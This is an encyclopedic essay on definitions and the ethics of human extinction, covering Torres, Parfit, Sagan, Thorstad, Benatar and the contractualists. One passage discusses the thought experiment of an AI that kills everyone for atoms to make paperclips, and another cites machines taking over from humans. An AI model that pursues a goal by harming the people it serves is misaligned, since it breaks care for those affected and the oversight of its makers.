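# Human extinction as a criterion of catastrophe

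## What human extinction means and how it became the reference point

Human extinction is the end of the human species, *Homo sapiens*. It could result from a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or an enormous volcanic eruption, or from human action, such as nuclear war, an engineered disease, or perhaps a machine that its makers cannot control. It could also happen without violence if too few people had children for too long. Philosophers and risk analysts commonly treat extinction as the worst thing that could happen to humanity. Some classify disasters by whether anyone would survive. Others judge how bad a lesser disaster is by comparing it with the loss of everyone. Both approaches depend on what "extinction" means, and people who use the term define it in several ways.

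The ordinary meaning of extinction comes from biology. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the world's biodiversity, counts a species as extinct when all its individuals have died, according to its glossary entry *extinction*. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies the same definition to people. On this definition, humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo did when the last dodo died. Conservationists list a species as extinct on the Red List, the standard register of threatened species, only when there is no reasonable doubt that every individual is dead. Nobody would be left to confirm human extinction, so anyone who wants to use it as a criterion has to apply it to forecasts.

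Finneron-Burns grants that the definition is simple and easy to apply. The problem with using it as a test of catastrophe is that every species eventually dies out. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived on Earth already have, and humans will too. In the Aeon essay *The ethics of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) writes that the Earth can support life for roughly another billion years. If the last people die at the end of that time, their deaths meet the biological definition, but few would class the event with nuclear war. Extinction becomes a candidate for disaster when it is premature, meaning that humanity ends well before it had to.

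"Premature" is harder to define for a species than for a person. Someone who dies at nine has died early compared with other people, but humanity has no such peers, so its extinction has to be compared with an estimate of how long humans would otherwise have survived. A war that killed everyone would be premature extinction if humanity otherwise had a hundred million good years ahead, but hardly so if an unstoppable asteroid were due a year later.

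A species can also end without anyone dying early. Torres expects Darwinian evolution, if nothing else, to turn *Homo sapiens* into a new species over the next million years. Each generation would look much like its parents, but a biologist comparing the first and the last might classify them as different species, though where to draw the line is disputed. People might also make their own replacements. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward cheerfully to a world in which thinking machines had taken over from humans. The population of *Homo sapiens* falls to zero in each of these histories, but that count doesn't show when it happened, whether anybody suffered, or what came afterwards.

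### Six kinds of extinction

Torres counts at least six kinds of extinction that matter for ethics: demographic, phyletic, terminal, final, premature and normative. One event can belong to several of these.

Demographic extinction is the least demanding sense of the term, requiring only that the number of living humans fall to zero. Suppose a pandemic kills everybody, and two centuries later an automated laboratory thaws stored embryos and raises children from them. Demographic extinction would have occurred, even though the population later recovered. Hardly anyone has this case in mind when they talk about extinction, but it shows that they usually assume, without saying so, that the species stays gone.

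The term "terminal extinction" makes that assumption explicit. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for Salon, uses it for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything succeeds the species. In the article's example, parents alter their children's genes, and within a generation or two a new "posthuman" species exists, perhaps with computers wired into its members' brains and no ageing. The remaining *Homo sapiens* eventually die out. This counts as terminal extinction even though our species has left successors.

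Final extinction is terminal extinction that leaves no successors. Many terminal extinctions would not be final, because successors would remain. The clearest example of final extinction would be an asteroid that killed everyone next century, before anyone had built or bred a successor. In the Aeon essay, Torres calls this the "prototypical conception" of human extinction, a complete end to the human story.

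The vocabulary has changed, which can confuse a reader who moves between texts. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, announces a survey by Torres and others. In a comment under the post, the survey's author uses an earlier vocabulary, in which "terminal extinction" means that a population falls to zero, stays there forever *and* leaves no successors. The 2023 articles call this final extinction. The later wording is more useful because it gives a separate name to the case people disagree about most, in which *Homo sapiens* is gone and something else carries on.

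The same comment also includes phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new species. The standard example is slow evolution over a million years. Unlike in the gene-editing story, where two populations exist side by side for a while and one dies out, the whole population changes, without a break in descent or the death of a last human.

Whether an extinction is premature depends only on when it happens. The show notes for *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, an October 2023 interview on FUTURES Podcast, list premature extinction separately from terminal, final and normative extinction. Extinction would be final whether an engineered virus wiped out humanity in 2100 or the last people died a billion years from now on a planet that had become too hot for life, but only the first would be premature.

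Normative extinction, unlike the other kinds, can't be identified without a value judgement. It happens when humans have successors but the successors lack something they ought to have. Torres's main example is consciousness. Machines might replace humanity and carry on its activities, such as writing poems and running experiments, without experiencing any of it. Someone who thinks that nothing matters without experience would find this future as empty as one with no successors. Torres also applies the idea to a well-known story about an artificial intelligence that is given the goal of making paperclips and kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. That would be terminal extinction, but not final extinction, because the machine is itself a successor. It would also be normative extinction for anyone who thinks that making paperclips is not a worthwhile use of the universe. Two people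 could agree on every fact about the successors and still disagree about whether normative extinction had occurred.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "human." Torres observes that scholars sometimes use it for *Homo sapiens* together with any descendants we might have, in which case our species could vanish without human extinction. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity more broadly still, as Earth-originating intelligent life. Read literally, this definition would make the paperclip machine part of humanity, so its victory would not end humanity. Bostrom plainly does not welcome such an outcome, so he needs some concept other than extinction to condemn it.

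### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

People often treat three other terms as synonyms for extinction. Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of the states, trade and technology on which large populations depend. Humans survive it and may or may not rebuild. A global catastrophe is an event that kills or harms people on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is premature extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth (writers differ over the exact wording). The table applies the four terms to six imaginary cases.

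| Case | Terminal extinction | Civilisational collapse | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills one person in ten, and societies recover | No | No | Yes | No |
| A nuclear war destroys industrial society, and survivors rebuild it over 500 years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same war, but nobody ever rebuilds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if most of the future's worth depended on recovery |
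| Everyone freely decides against having children | Yes | Only near the end | No, if nobody suffers by it | Yes, as premature extinction |
| An asteroid kills everyone next century | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species over a million years | Yes | No | No | Depends on what the new species is like |

The two nuclear wars might look exactly alike for the first century. Whether a collapse is an existential catastrophe depends on what people do long afterwards, so someone living through it could not tell. Extinction is a clearer criterion because nothing that happens later can change whether it was an existential catastrophe, at least if no frozen embryos remain.

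Some catastrophes that humans survive also seem to belong with extinction. Finneron-Burns describes one that leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive, able to feed themselves and have children but never to rebuild the population. She calls this case Last Man Standing. On a strict total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in all lives ever lived, it is somewhat better than extinction if the survivors' lives are good. Finneron-Burns doubts, plausibly, that people who work to prevent extinction would be comforted to learn that a few happy people had survived. A population that small would probably die out before long anyway. But if a few dozen people lived on in one valley for ten thousand years, humanity would have survived by the biological test, and that description would still seem to leave out most of what had happened.

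### A test and a yardstick

Human extinction has served as both a criterion and a benchmark. A criterion is a test for whether an event belongs to a class, such as catastrophes. A benchmark is a reference case against which people measure how bad other cases are. Arguments for using extinction in one way do not automatically support using it in the other.

If a war killed all but ten thousand of the world's eight billion people, it would not count as a catastrophe under an extinction criterion, and neither would a flood or an ordinary recession. Using extinction as a benchmark instead means asking how much worse the war would have been if the remaining ten thousand had also died. Someone who counts only deaths would say hardly any worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone, and concluded that the difference between the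 two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. An extinction criterion can be useful even if Parfit was wrong, because a sharp line helps people sort and plan, but a benchmark is of little use until someone has settled how bad extinction would be.

Torres does not think the loss of future people makes extinction worse, but still accepts that an extinction-causing catastrophe would be the worst possible disaster because "there is no disaster with a higher body count". That is true with eight billion people alive, but it depends on the size of the population. If humanity had died out when only a few tens of thousands of people existed, far fewer people would have died than in the Second World War. Anyone who thinks the early extinction would have been the greater calamity is judging by more than the number of deaths.

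The choice of benchmark has practical effects because risk analysts usually compare dangers by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, rather than comparing outcomes directly. If a danger has one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people and is otherwise harmless, its expected toll is 8,000,000,000 × 0.001, or eight million deaths. A second danger with an even chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of five million. The first danger ranks higher, although it will almost certainly never happen. If the analyst also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, the first figure may rise enormously while the second barely changes, which puts the first danger far ahead. If the analyst gives future generations no weight, the figures stay at eight million and five million, and a modest revision of either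 probability would close the gap.

### How extinction became the reference point

For most of Western history hardly anyone asked such questions, because hardly anyone thought that humans could die out. Scholars placed every kind of creature in a Great Chain of Being, a ranking of living things whose completeness reflected the perfection of God, so no kind could disappear, including humans. In the Daily Nous discussion, the survey's author names two further religious reasons, that humans have immortal souls and that they have a part in a plan for cosmic history that could not unfold without them. Some thinkers did consider human extinction possible, and *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) traces the idea back as far as the Presocratics, the Greek philosophers before Socrates.

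Fossils provided evidence that species could die out. Around 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier showed that certain large bones belonged to no living animal, and in the following decades Mary Anning dug the skeletons of unknown marine reptiles out of the cliffs at Lyme Regis in England. According to the University of Copenhagen, Charles Darwin later took it for granted that natural selection would drive some species to extinction, and he read rarity as a sign that a species was near its end. Humans were now seen as one species among others, which meant that they could die out too. This idea became easier to accept as religious belief weakened among educated people. But naturalists at first regarded extinction as a natural process that had little to do with human conduct, so there was little reason to ask whether human extinction would be wrong.

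Human extinction became the reference point for catastrophe because of nuclear weapons. Torres dates humanity's ability to annihilate itself to the invention of thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s. A nuclear war was never certain to kill everyone, but the possibility meant that people could now be to blame for extinction. In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan defined "omnicide" as the murder of everyone. The American writer Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982, when Cold War tension was again high. Torres quotes from it a puzzle that is still part of the subject. Extinction might appear to be the largest misfortune that mankind could suffer, yet Schell wrote that "it doesn't seem to happen to anybody", since the living will be dead and the unborn will never exist to miss their chance of life.

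Word counts from Google's collection of digitised books follow roughly the same course. Torres reports that the phrase "human extinction" was rare before the 1930s, became slightly more common after the Second World War, rose suddenly in the 1980s and declined as the Cold War ended. Its use has risen steeply since the 2000s, which Torres attributes to the climate crisis and to new technologies such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. These counts measure attention, which can grow even when the danger does not. In 2002 Bostrom published a paper that placed extinction in a wider class of "existential risks", along with futures in which humans survive but civilisation never recovers or a repressive world government takes hold.

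On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The statement's comparison is uneven because it sets the worst thing AI might do beside two general kinds of event. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave many survivors.

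The sentence also does not define extinction, so someone who wanted *Homo sapiens* to last forever and someone who wanted it to give way peacefully to digital minds could both have signed it. Torres argues that such statements are driven mainly by people who fear final and normative extinction but would not much mind terminal extinction, so long as the right successors took over. The evidence is a body of writing by philosophers and technologists in the same intellectual circles, some of whom do hope for posthuman descendants. Torres concedes that not every signatory shares this outlook. People who hope for posthuman descendants can also be horrified at the killing of everyone now alive.

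## Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Almost everyone agrees that killing everyone would be terrible for the people who died, but philosophers disagree about whether anything else about it would be terrible. All eight billion people now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them early and in pain. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) suggests that the key difference is whether others survive them. It is not obvious why that should matter so much. The most common argument that extinction involves a further loss, beyond the suffering and deaths of the people it kills, appeals to the people who would otherwise have lived later.

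Most discussions start from a comparison Parfit (1984) made on the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only deaths will therefore judge the difference between peace and the first war to be 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought that most people would also consider the first difference greater, and that they were badly wrong. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and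 that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were a single day, five thousand years would take up less than half a second. He thought the second war would be much worse because it would end a history that survivors of the first could continue.

The comparison only works if the survivors recover. If the last 80 million people died out over a few generations, the two wars would have almost the same result. Jonathan Schell had already drawn a similar contrast in *The Fate of the Earth*, where a few million people survive a nuclear holocaust on a still habitable planet, and their descendants may one day repopulate it.

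In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated how many future lives would be lost if a nuclear war caused human extinction. New studies suggested that smoke and dust from burning cities could darken and chill the planet, so that a war once expected to kill several hundred million people might kill everyone. Some people told Sagan that the difference was only one order of magnitude. He replied that the count should include the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that an average life would last about 100 years, and that humanity would survive for ten million years, roughly as long as a typical successful species. That period spans 100,000 lifetimes, which gives a total of about 500 trillion people. Sagan concluded that the stakes were a million times greater in a war that caused extinction than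 in one that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

That ratio treats a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who burns to death. Sagan didn't argue for this, and he offered the number only for readers who insisted on having one. Nor does the sum include anything about how well the 500 trillion people would live. Written out in full, the argument from future lives has three premises:

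1. If humanity avoids extinction, a great many more people will live.
2. Their lives, taken together, will be good.
3. It is a loss when people who would have had good lives never exist.

If all three premises are true, extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths, and with enough future people that loss is far greater than the loss from the deaths. The third premise follows directly from the total view, on which an extra happy life improves the world by the same amount whether it is the tenth or the ten-trillionth. But the total view also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people who flourish. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of the book looking for a theory that avoids it. Someone who rejects the total view can still accept that unlived good lives are a loss, but then has to explain how the loss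 grows with the number of lives.

### How many people would live?

Sagan assumed that if humanity avoided nuclear war, it would last as long as other successful species. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calculates how the numbers change if the danger persists. He begins with a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r.

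The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this century and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so this geometric series adds up to v(1 − r)/r. The entire future is worth four times v if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 times v if it is one in a thousand.

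If somebody could remove all of this century's risk but had no influence on later centuries, humanity would be certain to complete the present century, worth v, and would then face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. The total would be v + v(1 − r)/r, so the gain is v, whatever the size of the risk. Removing a 20 per cent risk is worth the same as removing a 0.1 per cent risk because, in this model, a dangerous century is usually followed by more dangerous centuries, which reduce the value of surviving it. Removing the 20 per cent risk raises the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, counting the present century, by 20 percentage points, while removing the 0.1 per cent risk raises the chance of reaching a future worth 1,000v by 0.1 percentage points.

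Reducing this century's risk by some fraction of its original size is worth that fraction of the value of a century of human life. An action that removed one trillionth of the risk would be worth one trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more. This is awkward for anyone who believes both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, as many who work on it do. Ord, for instance, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

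Thorstad tries several changes to the model that favour reducing risk. Future centuries might hold more people living better lives, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten or a hundred times as much as this one. Or people today might found institutions that make every later century safer too. The table gives the value of cutting risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent in one column and from 0.2 to 0.18 per cent in the other.

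| What the cut applies to | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only, every century worth the same | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| This century only, value growing in step with time | 0.5v | 50v |
| This century only, value growing with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Every century, every century worth the same | about 0.6v | about 56v |

The numbers are large only in the column where the risk is already low. Optimism about how good the future could be makes this problem worse for someone who thinks the risk is high, because a high risk makes humanity unlikely to reach the centuries that contain most of the value.

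*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines a well-known calculation by Nick Bostrom that has the same problem. Bostrom imagines one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a century each, twenty times Sagan's figure. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8), but the risk is that of dying out at any time during ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk per century has to fall below about two in a million. Even this small reduction would therefore require a degree of safety that no one knows how to bring about.

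People who think that extinction risk is high now can answer that it will not stay high. Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. Ord argues that the present level of risk is unsustainable, and that the dangerous period will therefore probably end within a few centuries. But this argument leaves open whether it will end because people get the danger under control or because the danger kills them.

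Removing this century's extinction risk is worth far more if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk afterwards is low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in ten thousand in every century after it. Surviving this century then opens up a future worth about 10,000v, so removing the 20 per cent risk is worth about 2,000v instead of v. That value falls to about 270v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 30v if it lasts twenty, because humanity still has to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. Thorstad argues that the evidence for such a time of perils is weak.

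His critics reply that it need not be strong. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online essay, argues that his conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk to almost nothing, and that such certainty is hard to justify. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in ten thousand after this century, and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 21v, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. A commenter under *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, complains that Thorstad neglects this kind of uncertainty. The commenter prefers the work of Christian Tarsney, whose models allow for it. This is a fair objection to treating r as known. But the enormous figures then come from a small probability that nobody can estimate well, and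 people who distrust arguments based on small chances of enormous value will not be persuaded.

Thorstad's result concerns the value of preventing extinction, but it also bears on Parfit's comparison. If humanity can expect only about four more centuries, a war that kills everyone destroys four centuries of human life. A war that kills almost everyone may also ruin much of that period while the survivors rebuild. The difference between the two wars might still be greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, but it would hardly be "very much greater", as Parfit claimed.

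*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses an economic model to study how the prospect of extinction affects patience. People can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children who will enjoy what they saved, but extinction removes the children too. In the model, a greater threat of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and gives them less incentive to spend money on avoiding it. This is one possible explanation for why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophe, though it leaves open how bad extinction would be.

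### Would their lives be good?

A long future is worth having only if the good in it outweighs the bad. Parfit returned to this issue late in life and wrote that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen responds that "might" is much weaker than "will". If the lives to come were bad on the whole, the size of the future would count in favour of extinction.

The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is a harm for every possible human being. Mogensen quotes him as writing that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". His argument depends on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If someone never exists, the absence of the pain they would have felt is good, but the absence of the pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is missing out on it. Any life with some pain in it therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage compared with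 never existing, so even a lifetime of joy with one headache would be a harm.

Many philosophers reject the asymmetry, but Mogensen grants it and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. A person's life might go in one of two ways. In one version, each half of the life contains a mild pleasure, worth 1, and no pain. Benatar accepts that this life is no worse than never existing. In the other version, the person enjoys great happiness in the first half, worth 5, and suffers slightly in the second, worth −1. Most people would choose the happier version. But if that version is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it can't be worse than never existing either. Benatar could avoid this result only by denying that it is ever better to accept some pain for greater happiness at another time, as people do when they train for a race.

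Todd May argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be morally desirable, because there is "just too much torment wreaked upon too many animals" and the torment will probably increase. He can make this argument while accepting that most human lives are good for the people who live them.

The facts that would settle this are hard to establish. Mogensen cites surveys in which about 84 per cent of people across the world describe themselves as very or quite happy, though Benatar thinks that people overrate their own lives. In 2007 American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat. Some observers think these birds have the most wretched lives of any farm animal. Others deny that the farms cause large-scale suffering, pointing to ample food and water and a death rate before slaughter of only 5 per cent. In the wild, the numbers of land vertebrates have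 fallen by an average of 28 per cent over four decades. If those animals had lives worth living, humans have destroyed a great deal of well-being. But if most wild animals starve or are killed by predators soon after birth, and their lives are bad, the decline might even be an improvement. In favour of human survival, Mogensen cites Ord's point that only humans or their descendants could protect the biosphere from the brightening of the Sun in about a billion years.

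Much also depends on how well-being adds up. On the ordinary total view, enough miserable chickens outweigh any number of happy people. Mogensen describes another version, on which goods such as understanding, creativity and autonomy take priority over any quantity of simple pleasure or discomfort. The best human lives could then outweigh any number of chicken lives that were only slightly bad. Anyone who accepts this ranking can answer part of May's case, but only if chicken lives are no worse than that.

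### Is it a loss if happy people never exist?

Even if the future would be long and good, losing it may not be bad, because there would be nobody to suffer the loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. In work published after his death, Parfit (2017) explained that the narrow form of such views implies that an Earth without people would not be worse than one with them, since it would be worse for no one. It also implies that people would do nothing wrong if they all chose to have no children and so ended human history. He thought these principles "deeply mistaken" because of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

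That is a reason to reject the views only if those achievements matter apart from their effects on particular people, which defenders of the views deny. Ordinary beliefs about having children also strongly support the views. Few people think that a couple who decide not to have a child have deprived that child of anything, but most think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly and die young. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry.

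Drawing on the philosopher John Broome, Mogensen thinks the asymmetry fails as an argument that extinction would be desirable. The argument starts from the fact that some of the billions of people yet to be born will have miserable lives. If their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of the others doesn't count in favor of creating them, then it would be better to create nobody.

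In one world, Afryea lives alone with a well-being of 5. A second world adds Beom-seok, whose life is barely worth living, at 1. On a person-affecting view, the second world is not worse than the first. A third world, where both have 4, is better than the second because the total is higher and neither person is badly off. So the third world can't be worse than the first, even though Afryea has lost something and the only compensation is an extra person who supposedly counts for nothing. In Broome's phrase, the neutral additions "swallow up" bad things. Happy future people could cancel the badness of miserable future lives in the same way. Mogensen adds that neutral lives would swallow up good things too, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may have trouble saying that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life is good.

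Contractualist philosophers have taken this furthest. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only for reasons of their own, so it isn't enough that the universe would contain less happiness. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applied this test to four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She concluded that a contractualist can admit only the last two.

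She excludes the unborn because a principle that allows us not to create someone places no burden on that person, who never exists if we follow it. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, rather than an interest itself. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, since nearly every action prevents some possible person from being born. It follows that an extinction in which nobody suffered against their will, such as a freely chosen end to having children, would wrong no one.

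This claim is about which acts are wrong. Someone could accept it and still think that a universe without people would be worse. An asteroid that killed everyone would wrong nobody either, but few people would conclude that it was harmless.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that even a contractualist can accept that the unborn have a claim. They use a distinction from Parfit's last paper. Existence can't be better for someone than never existing, since there would have been no one to be worse off, but a happy life can still be good for the person who lives it. Finneron-Burns treats people's interests as interests in avoiding burdens. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people also have an interest in receiving benefits, and that creating a happy person gives them a very large one. If we choose extinction, they say, we ignore the interests those people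 would have if they existed and were glad of it.

They also use the example of the miserable child. If we can wrong someone by creating them into a life of agony, then the effects of coming into existence can matter morally. To address the worry that nearly everything would become wrong, they propose that benefits to people who exist anyway should take priority over the benefit of being created. The claims of the unborn would then have some weight without overriding everyone else's.

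The example of the miserable child gives Beard and Kaczmarek only limited help, because the child exists and can complain, while a happy person who is never created cannot. Finneron-Burns's whole case rests on that difference. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that what matters is how the person would fare in the future where they exist, but she has no obvious reason to agree. They admit that none of their arguments could force a contractualist to change position. Their priority rule also weakens the argument from future lives, which depends on the huge number of people in the future. If the claims of living people come first, it is unclear how much the 500 trillion future people add.

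Everyday decisions don't settle whether future lives count. Broome observes that officials deciding whether a safer road is worth the money ignore the descendants of the people it would save, although those descendants will probably have far more well-being in total than the people themselves. This looks like evidence that we don't count future lives, but Beard and Kaczmarek suggest instead that nobody has any idea how those descendants will fare. When we do know something, as with genetic screening that could spare future children a disability, we count the effects on them. But screening usually affects which child is born, or how healthy it is, and someone may care about that while thinking it no loss if no child is born at all.

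### What people say when asked

Parfit offered no evidence that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war with survivors than between that war and one that kills everyone. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested the claim in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and from British students. Participants ranked three futures: one without a catastrophe, one with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one with a catastrophe that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw this basic version picked the difference between the two catastrophes, so Parfit was right about the majority.

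The researchers then varied the question. When it concerned zebras instead of humans, a little under half of the participants picked the difference between the catastrophes. The share was about the same when the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody. It was about half when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and about three quarters when they said that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and much better future. The share in the basic version seems to be low largely because billions of violent deaths draw participants' attention, and much less because participants firmly believe that future people don't count. But telling participants that the future will be wonderful grants two of the three premises, and about a quarter of them still weren't persuaded.

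People can judge extinction bad without considering it the most pressing public problem. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2023) found that laypeople make preventing extinction a priority, but don't place it above all other social issues.

### Equivalence, further loss and pro-extinctionism

Torres sorts the possible answers into three positions by distinguishing going extinct, a process that people live through, from being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. This resembles the distinction between dying and being dead. A person can fear the pain of dying without fearing being dead, or fear both.

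Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of what happens in going extinct. If a plague kills everyone, the suffering and early deaths are bad on these views, but the empty world that follows makes the outcome no worse. Torres holds such a view. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, because of what the world then lacks. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, though almost all of them still regard mass killing as terrible. Benatar rejects any extinction by killing and would have people die out by ceasing to have children.

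Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of how bad a catastrophe is as it kills more and more people. All three camps can accept that the badness rises with the number of deaths, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think the line stops rising and stays level. Further-loss theorists think it jumps, and Parfit thinks the jump is far larger than the entire rise before it. Pro-extinctionists think the line turns down, though not necessarily far enough to offset the badness of the deaths.

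The three positions are easier to tell apart if nobody dies early. Suppose that everyone freely decides not to have children and doesn't regret it, and the last people die of old age 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, and a pro-extinctionist may be pleased. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held the total view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But people can find this ending sad for reasons other than the lost happiness of trillions. Parfit noted that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness could share his judgement about the two wars, because extinction would also end science, art and the slow progress towards a just world.

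## Reasons to value humanity beyond the number of lives

Someone can think that creating happy people is no gain and still regard human extinction as a great loss, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett did. In 1978 he denied that the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, yet he wanted humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" to continue. He called this a personal preference and didn't expect it to convince anyone else. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, suspects that a real reason lies behind the preference. Several other philosophers also think such reasons exist, though they disagree about what they are. They all try not to rely on the premise that it is a loss when happy people never exist.

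### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anybody. He points to humans' ability to use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and science, and have a sense of history. A person who calls a cathedral magnificent but doesn't mind whether it burns down hasn't really understood what is magnificent about it. Similarly, Frick thinks that anyone who recognises humanity's value will be disposed to make sure that it survives. On this argument, the thing lost in extinction is humanity itself.

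Frick's view gives a reason to prolong humanity but not to enlarge it. Suppose that ten trillion people will ever live, all equally happy. They could live ten billion at a time over a thousand generations, or all at once, spread across many planets, and leave no descendants. On the total view, the two histories are equally good, and the crowded one would be better if it contained one more happy person. On Frick's view, the long history is better. He argues that cherishing or protecting something doesn't commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. People who care about the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, want it to last without wanting a second one.

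Finneron-Burns, who supplies the Sphinx example, thinks that Frick's reasoning shifts between two meanings. If the valuable thing is *humanity*, the remark about instances doesn't apply, because there can't be more than one humanity. People living on separate planets without any contact would still belong to the same one. The remark makes better sense if the valuable things are *humans*. But valuing humans doesn't commit us to creating more of them, and if nobody does, humanity dies out within a lifetime. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

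The trouble, she suggests, is that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. Humanity is more like a forest. Someone who wants a forest to last needn't want more forests, but must want new trees, because the old ones will eventually fall. It is unclear how many trees make a forest, or how many people make up humanity.

Comparing humanity to a forest seems to help Frick more than it hurts him. A forester can have a reason to replace a dead oak without having a reason to enlarge the forest. Frick can say that humanity has final value and that new people are needed to keep it going. Finneron-Burns thinks that anyone who treats humanity as something greater than individual people must explain how to prolong it without creating people. But a forest is also more than its present trees, and nobody expects to prolong it without planting. It also matters little that the minimum number of people is vague, since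 foresters manage without an exact minimum number of trees.

Frick needs to say which features a population must keep to be what he values, and according to Finneron-Burns his paper leaves that open. He does want humanity to flourish, not merely to "grimly soldier on", and he accepts that the reason to preserve it would give way if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

### What later generations do for the living

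Samuel Scheffler considers what people who are already alive would lose if they knew humanity was going to end. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, though perhaps only because the asteroid would kill their friends and children. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks that people would still be dismayed, and that many would stop caring about much of what had filled their lives.

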